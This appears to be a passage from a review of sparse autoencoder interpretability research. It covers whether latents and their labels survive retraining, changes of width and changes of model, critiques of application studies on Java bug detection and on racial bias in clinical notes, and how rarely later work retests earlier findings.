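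This study supports the original claim that such a latent exists, and would have undermined it if the search had found nothing. It also suggests that repeated selection is poor evidence of an effect, since 21 of the 22 latents failed to show one. But even this team ran the search again instead of starting from the latents in the original paper, and cited Deng and colleagues and Chou and colleagues only as background.

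### Bugs in Java functions

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small and the 16,384-latent Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Their data came from three collections of Java functions, each in a buggy and a corrected version. There were 488 pairs from Defects4J, 90 from GitBug-Java and 162 from a Java version of HumanEval, whose bugs are artificial. They ranked latents by

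$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,z_j(\text{buggy}_i) - z_j(\text{patched}_i)\,\right|$$

where *z*<sub>j</sub> is the latent's value and *N* is the number of training pairs. The top latents then went into a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change. If a latent falls from 5 to 1 after one bug fix and rises from 1 to 5 after another, its average absolute difference is 4. It ranks high because it is sensitive to edits, even though its value doesn't indicate which version has the bug.

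The best F1 scores were 0.89 on GitBug-Java with Gemma, 0.76 on Defects4J with GPT-2 small and 0.67 on HumanEval with Gemma. According to the paper, the Gemma classifiers did better than the baselines on all three collections. The baselines included classifiers based on word frequencies and three neural networks that the team fine-tuned for the task (GraphCodeBERT and two ModernBERT models).

The scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the functions are buggy, so labelling every function buggy gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, which equals the best HumanEval result. The GitBug-Java test set has only about 36 functions, so each error changes the score substantially, and the remaining 144 or so are very few for fine-tuning a large network. The paper also doesn't describe separate validation data for choosing the layer and the number of latents. If the headline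 scores come from the combinations that did best on the test set, they are too high.

The most important omission is a classifier trained on the raw activations, a baseline that Kantamneni and colleagues had found hard to beat. Melo and colleagues cite that work. Without this baseline, their experiment shows that the two models' activations contain some information about bugs, but not that the dictionary makes the information easier to use.

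The paper gives two latents as examples. Latent 6111 in GPT-2 small was more active where a function assembled a web address incorrectly, and latent 1987 at layer 0 of Gemma was active on conditional logic. Neither description is specific to bugs, since correct functions also contain addresses and conditions. The paper cautions that its latents may reflect superficial patterns in the text.

### Race in clinical notes

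Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, took Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, and applied them to the chat versions, at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. They used hospital discharge summaries for patients recorded as Black or white; only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. They took each latent's highest value in each summary and trained a logistic regression on these values to predict the patient's race, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

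The latent with the largest weight was 6364 in the 2B model and 14766 in the 9B model. Alone, they predicted race with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.72, respectively. Both fire on phrases such as "African-American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. Listing the words a latent fires on can therefore reveal an association that a short label would omit. Ahsan and Wallace also wrote new labels from clinical text, because Neuronpedia's labels didn't always fit it. For example, one latent labelled as being about vehicle repairs fired on heart valve replacements.

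They then steered with each latent and asked the model whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Steering with latents for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the 2B model and raised it by 9 points in the 9B model. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason.

The size of this effect is weak evidence of how strongly race affects ordinary answers. Ahsan and Wallace used separate notes to choose the steering strength, scoring each strength by the share of "Yes" answers divided by a measure of how unnatural the text was, which favoured strengths that produced "Yes". The latents for white patients also came from later layers, because the candidates in the middle layers fired on phrases like "white blood cell".

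The paper's most useful result is a contrast between an artificial task and more realistic ones. In the artificial task, the model invented a patient with a given condition, and the table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Model | Unmodified | Instruction to avoid stereotypes | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
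| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing the latent worked better than the instruction in all three cases. But Ahsan and Wallace also replaced the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, and they don't report the effect of the reconstruction alone, so some of the change may come from reconstruction error.

In the realistic tasks, the model read a patient's notes and judged the risk of a condition, or decided whether to give a patient pain medication. Changing only the patient's stated race shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" in all five tests. Ablating all seven race-related latents in the 2B model, or all nine in the 9B model, slightly reduced this gap in two tests and had no effect in the other three. Asking the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four tests and over-corrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that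 information about race may be more dispersed in complex tasks, where it is mixed with medical information.

### What another researcher could take over

All five main studies offer a method that others can copy. Their findings about particular latents are harder to reuse, partly because the papers often omit some of the information needed to locate those latents.

| Study | Latents named | Missing from the written address |
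|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 13788 at layer 10, Gemma 2 2B | Dictionary width |
| Chou and colleagues | None by number in the main text | Index numbers |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 22 in each model, with the effect of each | L0 for Gemma 2 |
| Melo and colleagues | 6111 in GPT-2 small; 1987 at layer 0, Gemma 2 2B | Layer of 6111; L0 of 1987 |
| Ahsan and Wallace | 7 race-related latents in the 2B model and 9 in the 9B model | L0 |

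Four of these papers link to their code, which may supply the missing details. Ahsan and Wallace also reproduce the Neuronpedia dashboards for their two main latents. Nguyen and colleagues' table is the most useful starting point because it includes the latents that failed. A researcher interested in translation could look for the earlier latents or attention heads that activate latent 5717. For Ahsan and Wallace's latents, a good next step would be to test whether the belligerence effect appears at natural values, as Che and Li did for the entity latents.

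It may be unfair to expect this kind of continuity from application papers, since someone building a bug detector doesn't need to explain how GPT-2 small uses latent 6111. Applications also need different things from the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a method for controlling the output language strengthens information about language, while a method for searching documents across languages removes it. Both projects could succeed without needing each other's latents.

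This defence makes the comparison with simpler methods more important, because an application paper has to show that the dictionary helps with the application. The defence also doesn't cover claims about the model. Melo and colleagues, for instance, treat the activity of latent 6111 as a sign that GPT-2 small can locate security risks in code, a claim that would need evidence even if the bug detector worked perfectly. Ahsan and Wallace are more careful about the practical value of their method, concluding that it is still unclear whether dictionaries are more useful than careful prompting in realistic clinical tasks.

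## Whether a latent and its label keep their meaning

Several of those application papers left out part of a latent's address, and even a complete address identifies only one set of numbers in one dictionary. Che and Li could retest latent 7957 in Gemma 2 2B because they had downloaded the same weights as Ferrando and colleagues. If that latent marks something in the model, a new dictionary trained on the same activations should contain a similar latent. The label should also hold for text unlike the examples it was based on.

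### Retraining with another seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed. Each SAE in the main pair had 32,768 latents and was trained on the outputs of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

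Index numbers are arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched the latents by direction. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same match both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46°, but unrelated directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular.

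Only 42% of the latents met this standard. In dictionaries with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% did. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were wider or had a higher L0, and more when they were trained longer.

Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could predict where it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Yet its similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A good label therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same latent.

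Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Similar latents in two of these dictionaries are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, since the similarity may come partly from the shared seed. They raised this doubt about a study that had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

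### How often a latent returns

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 small and calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a match for each latent *i*:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a decoder direction at cosine} \ge 0.7}{95}$$

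A latent with a match in 57 of them scores 0.6. The average score was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it scored at least 0.95 and unstable if it scored 0.05 or less. They then compared several designs, all with 16,384 latents.

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
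| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations worst. Paulo and Belrose had also found them more consistent than TopK. More training reduced the unstable share in the TopK dictionaries, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that a dictionary can function well without reproducible latents.

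Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B. At layer 12, close to latent 7957's layer, 56% of latents were stable and only 1% were unstable. These figures suggest that a retrained dictionary would probably contain a counterpart to latent 7957, but they can't show whether this particular latent would have one. Their test was also more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it left out the encoder directions.

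In GPT-2 small, removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Labels for unstable latents contained the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (39% against 11%) and the word "phrase" less often (4% against 32%). A latent that seems to respond to words beginning with "Tro" is therefore a riskier basis for later work than one that seems to respond to the phrase "no longer".

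A latent in one dictionary can have no match in a second, even though both dictionaries represent the same information. Suppose a property occupies a plane, as the weekdays do. One training run might cover the plane with latents at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with latents at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each set can reconstruct any point in the plane. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none match by the 0.7 rule.

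Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 small, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents well. The shared region had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the full space, so some overlap would occur by chance. Still, the result suggests that claims about a group of latents and the space they cover may hold across runs more reliably than claims about any one latent.

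### Whether dictionaries ought to agree

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but not a list of the features the model really uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, objected that researchers were giving up on consistency too soon. They proposed that every new dictionary come with a score for how well it agrees with a retrained copy:

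$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\text{matchings}} \sum_{(i,j)} |\cos(d_i, d'_j)|$$

This is the average similarity between the decoder directions of the *n* matched pairs. On Pythia-160M, TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents reached 0.80.

The score of 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that match. Three pairs with similarities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.42 average 0.80, but only two pass the 0.7 test. Song and colleagues also ignored the encoder and used narrower dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did, so both the 0.80 and the 42% could be right.

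The two groups do disagree about design. Song and colleagues found TopK among the most consistent designs and ReLU less consistent. They point out that their ReLU dictionary had many latents that seldom fired, which pulled down its average. Latents that seldom fired were less consistent in general. In the TopK dictionaries, those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent.

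Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to hope for better. Two dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct suitable data perfectly with exactly *k* active latents and no two different sets of *k* values produce the same activation. Real dictionaries don't reconstruct perfectly, so this is an ideal they may approach.

Their artificial data also show that two runs can disagree even when both succeed. With 80 true features and 160 latents, each dictionary recovered the features very well (0.95 on the same scale), but two dictionaries agreed with each other less (0.77). When there are more latents than features, training can use the extra ones in many ways.

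Consistency matters in practice because it would let researchers keep their interpretations when they change dictionaries. In Song and colleagues' tests, a language model rated the similarity of matched latents' labels from 1 to 10. Pairs of latents with a cosine similarity above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Researchers could therefore reuse a latent's label for a close match in another dictionary, but not for every match the algorithm makes.

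A group that has to use a method whose latents vary between training runs can still train several dictionaries and keep the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from the latents that recurred most often and trained them briefly, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Training several dictionaries is easy on GPT-2 small, but most groups can't afford to train even one on larger models.

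### Changing the size

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues studied what happens when the number of latents changes. They defined a canonical set of units as unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts).

An earlier study by Anthropic had already shown that a latent can split into several in a wider dictionary. One latent for Base64 text became three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting were the only change, a wider dictionary would represent the same features in more detail. Leask and colleagues tested this by "stitching", moving latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and measuring the reconstruction error.

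Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the narrow dictionary reconstructs it as (2, 0), with a squared error of 1. Adding a latent from the wide dictionary that contributes (0, 1) removes the error, so that latent is novel. Adding one that contributes (2, 0) gives (4, 0) and raises the error to 5, because the reconstruction now includes the same information twice. A latent like this can replace its counterpart in the narrow dictionary but shouldn't be added alongside it.

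Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity instead. For the GPT-2 small dictionaries, they treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were novel compared with the next smaller dictionary, which had 768. One of the novel latents fired on "make sure". When it was active, the narrower dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice the increase in the wider dictionary's error. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* had earlier reported a novel share of about 35%.

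Leask and colleagues also stitched two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, but lowered the cosine similarity threshold for a match to 0.4. Directions up to 66° apart can therefore count as a match, which is a looser standard than in the seed studies.

### Taking "Einstein" apart

Some latents in the wider dictionaries resembled several latents in the narrower ones. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, and it uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it uses only one. Training rewards using fewer active latents, so it favours the nine combined latents, much as it favours absorption, even though none of them represents blue on its own.

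The researchers looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, a dictionary trained on the decoder directions of another dictionary. They applied a meta-SAE with 2,304 "meta-latents" to a GPT-2 small dictionary with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE represented each latent as a sum of about four meta-latents on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

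GPT-4o mini then had to match descriptions of a latent's meta-latents to the latent's own description, choosing from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also pointed in directions similar to those of latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, so they were not just an artifact of the second training run.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the decomposition was incomplete. Its parts may not be atomic either, because a meta-SAE is itself a dictionary of a chosen size. The researchers did not train one on Gemma Scope. Their results show that whether GPT-2 small has an "Einstein latent" depends on the dictionary's width, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing one to suit the task. Failing to find the same latent at another width is weak evidence against an earlier claim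 about it, because several latents, or part of one, may fill its role there.

### Labels for an untrained network

Labels need a separate test, because retraining and stitching don't check them. Researchers usually have a language model use the label to predict where the latent fires. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They trained dictionaries on the resulting activations and labelled 100 latents from each dictionary.

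The judge decided whether the tokens marked in each passage fitted the label. For the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, labels from the random networks scored about as well as labels from the trained one. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. In another control, every token got fresh random input each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

This suggests that the random networks scored well because they preserved the identity of the words. Even with random weights, a network responds in a fairly consistent way to "Tuesday", and a latent that fires on "Tuesday" is easy to label. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens each latent responded to, using the entropy

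$$H = -\sum_{v} \pi_v \log \pi_v$$

where π<sub>v</sub> is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *v*. A latent that fires on a single token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores about 2.1. In the trained models, the average rose from layer to layer. In the random ones, it stayed low, as their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

A high label score therefore shows that the label fits the latent, but not that the model learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues found that retraining the dictionary with a different seed is a better test. On a GPT-2 with random weights, labels could score well, but hardly any latents reappeared across seeds. For a claim about a particular latent, a counterpart in a second dictionary is stronger evidence than a higher label score.

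### One sentence in two alphabets

A label can also fit the text it came from and fail on other text. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, June 2026) tested Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope 2 latents in Gemma 3 27B. It used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Fixed rules convert one alphabet to the other without loss, so the alphabet can change while the words stay the same.

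Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Karne listed the latents active at the final token of each text, then measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of latents in both by the number in either. If two texts each activate 15 latents and share 10, the overlap is 10/20, or 0.5.

| What differs between the texts | Average overlap |
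|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language, with the same alphabet (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| The same, with unrelated meanings | 0.13 |

The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that many latents respond to meaning. Karne then selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic rather than a language or particular wording. If the labels were right, these latents should also have fired on the Serbian versions. They failed to fire on the Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase, and on Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. These failures increased in later layers.

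The factor of four is probably too high. Karne acknowledges that choosing latents by their response to English and Russian favours those languages. The study also looked only at the final token, so a latent that fired earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. And its dictionaries had an L0 of only 10 to 20, where latents tend to miss cases, as the spelling research on Gemma 2 showed. The difference between the two alphabets is more reliable because the selection used neither form of Serbian.

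The misses were about as common when Karne included latents with other kinds of label, so the labels' wording wasn't the cause. The latents have a limited range that isn't given in their labels. Someone who uses a latent labelled "deception" to monitor a model might not know that it can miss deception in Serbian.

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 covers a different model from Gemma Scope, so researchers can reuse the method and a description of what to look for, but not the latent addresses.

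Within the new release, McDougall and colleagues made some comparisons easier by starting the chat models' dictionaries from the finished base dictionaries and continuing training on the chat models' own responses. Each latent in a chat dictionary therefore began as the latent with the same index in the base dictionary. Further training can still change its direction, so a researcher should compare the two directions before assuming the latents mean the same thing. When the team started a dictionary spanning several layers from single-layer ones in a similar way, its decoder directions moved during training but stayed fairly close to where they began.

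The release also includes dictionaries trained with other random seeds, at four layers of each model and for one combination of width and L0. A researcher who finds an interesting latent in one of these dictionaries can look for it in another training run without having to do that training, which wasn't possible with the first Gemma Scope. These dictionaries are only a small part of the release, so most latents can't be checked this way.

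It may even be possible to carry a direction from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted a simple map between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model:

$$x_{large} \approx A\,x_{small} + b$$

If a latent adds *z* times its direction *d* to the smaller model's activation, the matching change in the larger model is *z* times *Ad*, where *A* is the matrix that maps the smaller model's activations to the larger model's. Chen and colleagues used such maps to transfer whole dictionaries, and concluded that small and large models represent text in similar ways. The later version of their paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, reports that starting from a transferred dictionary can halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model.

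This suggests that a finding can survive a change of index numbers if researchers record the direction and can match it. However, the map produces a direction for every latent, including those that arose by chance in one training run. Someone who used the map to carry latent 7957 into Gemma 3 would still have to test whether the new direction separates known names from unknown ones, and whether the model uses it.

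## How often later work returns to earlier findings

Researchers can sometimes carry a latent into a new dictionary or even a new model, but they have to want to follow up on it. Individual cases can't show how often researchers follow up, because the best-documented findings tend to be the ones that later work returned to. A survey of the field, a sample of papers and the priorities of the groups that release and host dictionaries give a broader picture.

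### A survey of 138 studies

Lamsiyah and colleagues collected 199 records on SAEs in language processing, with a cutoff of 12 October 2026, and kept 138 studies. One dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026. They assigned each study a main topic, and methods for analysing latents (33 studies) and dictionary design (28) make up 44% of the total, so a large part of the field works on the SAE method itself.

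The survey has no count of the models or dictionaries that studies used. The closest figures come from labels for what each study did. Among studies that used or compared existing dictionaries, 64 described latents or representations, 55 edited or built something, 18 made predictions or diagnoses, and seven traced how one component depends on another. A study could have several labels, so these figures can't be added, but at least 64 of the 138 studies worked with an existing dictionary. Across the whole survey, at most 12 studies were labeled as tracing.

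The results are hard to compare even when studies share a model. In one study of sentiment in Gemma 2 2B, amplifying a circuit of latents raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. An unlearning study tested only the biology questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the answer options. Of 1,273 questions, 172 qualified for the first-generation Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B. A third study repaired wrong answers by adjusting latents toward the known correct answer, so its success rate can't be compared with that of a system that has to find its own mistakes.

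Steering strengths don't transfer between dictionaries either. A latent with a value of 5 and a decoder direction of length 1 contributes as much to the activation as one with a value of 2.5 and a direction of length 2, but adding 1 to each value moves the activation twice as far in the second case. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the lengths of decoder directions.

Their main conclusion about mechanisms is that a latent can be useful for control even when the explanation of it is wrong. They illustrate this with a model state of three numbers, whose output is the sum of the last two. Prompt A gives (2, 0, 1) and prompt B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The model ignores the first number, and the third causes the difference. Now patch B with A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0):

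$$(0,0,0) + \frac{(2,0,1)\cdot(1,1,0)}{2}\,(1,1,0) = (1,1,0)$$

The output is now 1, as it is for A, but the third number hasn't changed. The patch copied information from a number that doesn't affect the model's output into one that was zero for both prompts. A later group that built on this result would look for the mechanism in the wrong place.

### Old dictionaries as test material

Many researchers use a released dictionary to try out a new method. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) took 2,048 of the 24,576 latents in Bloom's layer 6 dictionary for GPT-2 small. They represented each latent as a graph of up to 30 tokens that often appear near its strong activations, with links between tokens that occur together, and then grouped latents with similar graphs into ten clusters.

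To grade the clusters, they labelled each latent by the kind of character that dominates its tokens, such as letters or symbols. Purity is the share of latents whose label matches the most common label in their cluster.

| Basis for the clusters | Overall purity | Purity of clusters dominated by letters |
|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | No such cluster |
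| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The graphs found a cluster dominated by letters, which the decoder directions missed. Symbols apparently dominated every cluster based on decoder directions, so the score of 0.754 for those clusters is probably just the share of symbol latents in the sample. The graphs scored barely higher, and counting tokens worked better than either. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts and make no claim about what any latent does in the model.

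The results of one study that used only Bloom's weights don't depend on any earlier finding about layer 6. The study credits the dictionary collection to papers from OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't cite Bloom's release, so a count of citations of Bloom would miss it.

Gulko and colleagues used 93 released dictionaries to test CE-Bench, their measure of interpretability. They trained none themselves, partly to save computation and partly so that they could compare their scores with SAEBench's. For each pair of contrasting stories about the same subject, they compared the average latent values. The final score combines the largest contrast between the stories (*C*), the largest departure from the average over all subjects (*I*) and a penalty for the dictionary's sparsity measure (*S*):

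$$\text{score} = C + I - 0.25\,S$$

On the 48 dictionaries with published SAEBench scores, CE-Bench ranked 77.3% of pairs in the same order as SAEBench, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This figure is somewhat inflated because Gulko and colleagues chose the penalty weight of 0.25 to maximise agreement. Without the penalty, agreement was 70.1%. The two benchmarks could be compared directly because the dictionaries' weights were shared, though the result depends on SAEBench's scores being sound. CE-Bench does build on earlier work, but that work is about the dictionaries themselves.

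### Sorting a sample by kind of reuse

Of the studies described so far, 26 are from 2025 or 2026, have named authors, and ran Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small or Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 in their own experiments. They are only a sample of such studies. Since all of them reused weights, the table places each study by the most demanding use it made of earlier work beyond that. Machine-written labels don't count as earlier findings.

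| What the study reused | Number | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with no earlier finding at stake | 14 | Ahsan and Wallace; Casademunt and colleagues; Chou and colleagues; Cywiński and colleagues (May 2025); Deng and colleagues; Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues; Galeone and colleagues; Gur-Arieh and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues; Melo and colleagues; Moghadasi and Ghaderi; Vafaii and colleagues; Wu and colleagues (*AxBench*); Xinwei Wu and others |
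| A method or question from work on another model | 2 | Marks and colleagues; Nainani and colleagues |
| A claim about dictionaries or about ways of testing methods | 7 | Arad and colleagues; Chanin; Cywiński and colleagues (October 2025); Gulko and colleagues; Jørgensen and Hansen; Karvonen and colleagues; Leask and colleagues |
| A claim about GPT-2 small or Gemma 2 | 3 | Che and Li; Modell and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |

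At least two studies re-examined specific latents that another group had used. Che and Li retested the entity latents, and Arad and colleagues reran latents from *AxBench*. Only Che and Li wanted to find out what the latents do in the model.

Some placements are debatable. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, could move to the third row, because they tested a widespread hope about probes. The bottom row is harder to add studies to, since a study belongs there only if its results bear on an earlier claim about the same model. Three out of 26 probably overestimates the share for the field, because this sample comes from a search for follow-ups to particular findings.

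The survey's appendices offer a rough check, since Lamsiyah and colleagues weren't looking for follow-ups. The appendices summarize about ten studies that used Gemma 2 or a GPT-2 model, and none of the summaries includes a retest of an earlier claim about what the model computes. The closest is a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, who looked for text that contradicted the descriptions of selected latents and revised those descriptions accordingly. But the summaries are short and may leave out retests.

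### Two lists of open problems

Both Gemma Scope reports end with lists of problems that the team hoped others would work on. Lieberum and colleagues listed 25 in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues listed 22 in 2025. Eighteen problems appear on both lists, some of them reworded.

| Status in 2025 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 18 | Why latents split; how much dictionaries miss; what fine-tuning changes; how models add |
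| Dropped | 7 | Whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts; how to measure interpretability; how to capture circular features |
| New | 4 | Comparing SAEs with simple baselines; removing spurious correlations; finding hidden goals; explaining failures such as hallucination |

McDougall and colleagues write that the list changed because they have become more interested in large circuits and in debugging strange behaviour, and less interested in new SAE designs. They do not cite solved problems as a reason. The list no longer includes any of the three problems under the 2024 heading "Improvements to SAEs". One of them, how to represent circular features, came directly from the weekday research on GPT-2 small. Another was features spread across several layers, which the release itself still addresses by including dictionaries that span layers.

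Some of the problems the team kept now reflect newer results, mainly about methods. On splitting, the team now asks whether Matryoshka dictionaries help, and its question about fine-tuning cites the readable traces that Minder and colleagues found.

The addition problem is the only one on either list about how a particular model does something. The model changed from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 3 4B, and the 2025 list doesn't include an answer for Gemma 2 2B.

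### Forty models on one site

Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models in mid-October 2026, with versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 near the top and GPT-2 small last. Twelve were Qwen models and ten were versions of Gemma 3. Most of the findings here concern GPT-2 small and the five versions of Gemma 2, which together made up only six of the 40.

The list already includes two generations of Gemma newer than Gemma 2, though its entries have no dates and hosting a model doesn't mean that anyone is studying it. Some of the dictionaries for new models come from individual researchers, such as David Chanin, who released sets for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5.

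Neuronpedia's featured tools have also changed. Three of the newest are Anthropic's Jacobian Lens, a viewer for attention heads, and a method that translates a model's internal states into text, none of which is an SAE. But the site still hosts the older dictionaries, and its example of an attribution graph is still the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B. Anyone can return to an old latent, which suggests that lack of access isn't the main reason so few people do.

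### What released dictionaries are for

In its announcement of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind credits the original release with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets known by a model and on training safer models. It names no studies, but the topics match those of Ferrando, Cywiński, Casademunt and their colleagues. This is a fair description of the research activity, but the results are more modest. The best-known latents for hallucination had little measurable effect at natural values, and methods without a dictionary were better at extracting most of the secrets. Google DeepMind had already given SAE research lower priority in March 2025.

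In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) defend SAEs by arguing that the negative results all come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept at the start, such as detecting basketball players or steering toward the Golden Gate Bridge. Other methods have advantages on these tasks. For example, a probe on the raw activations can use information that the dictionary loses. In the positive results, the researcher uses the SAE to find the concept. A researcher might ask which properties of a headline predict clicks and learn that surprise is one of them. The paper calls such a concept "unknown", even if it is familiar, because the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand.

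This distinction explains much of the disagreement about SAEs, but it is a weaker defence of released dictionaries. The headline research used SAEs trained on headlines, and the other main example is Anthropic's study of Claude. Neither used a public dictionary for an open model. The defence also makes follow-up work on latents less important, because once researchers have used a dictionary to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can test it on new headlines without returning to the latent. Discoveries about how a language model works still need follow-up tests on the model.

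Others want common standards so that results from different groups can be compared. Song and colleagues proposed a consistency score for every new dictionary, and Gulko and colleagues want an interpretability measure that gives the same result every time because it doesn't use a language model as a judge. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest a test that addresses reuse more directly. Researchers would match latents across training runs, then check whether steering with the matched latents has the same effect, using unmatched latents as a control. This would show whether a finding about what a latent does still holds in another dictionary, which similar directions alone can't establish.

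A more radical option is to stop using latents as the unit of analysis for some questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest considering neurons or attention heads when a researcher has a specific hypothesis about a computation. They cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) as reasons to compare SAEs with parts of the model itself. They find SAEs more compelling when a researcher needs a detailed vocabulary for discovery or for comparisons across many questions. Later groups could find the same neurons and heads without a dictionary, but they couldn't carry a finding from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 this way.
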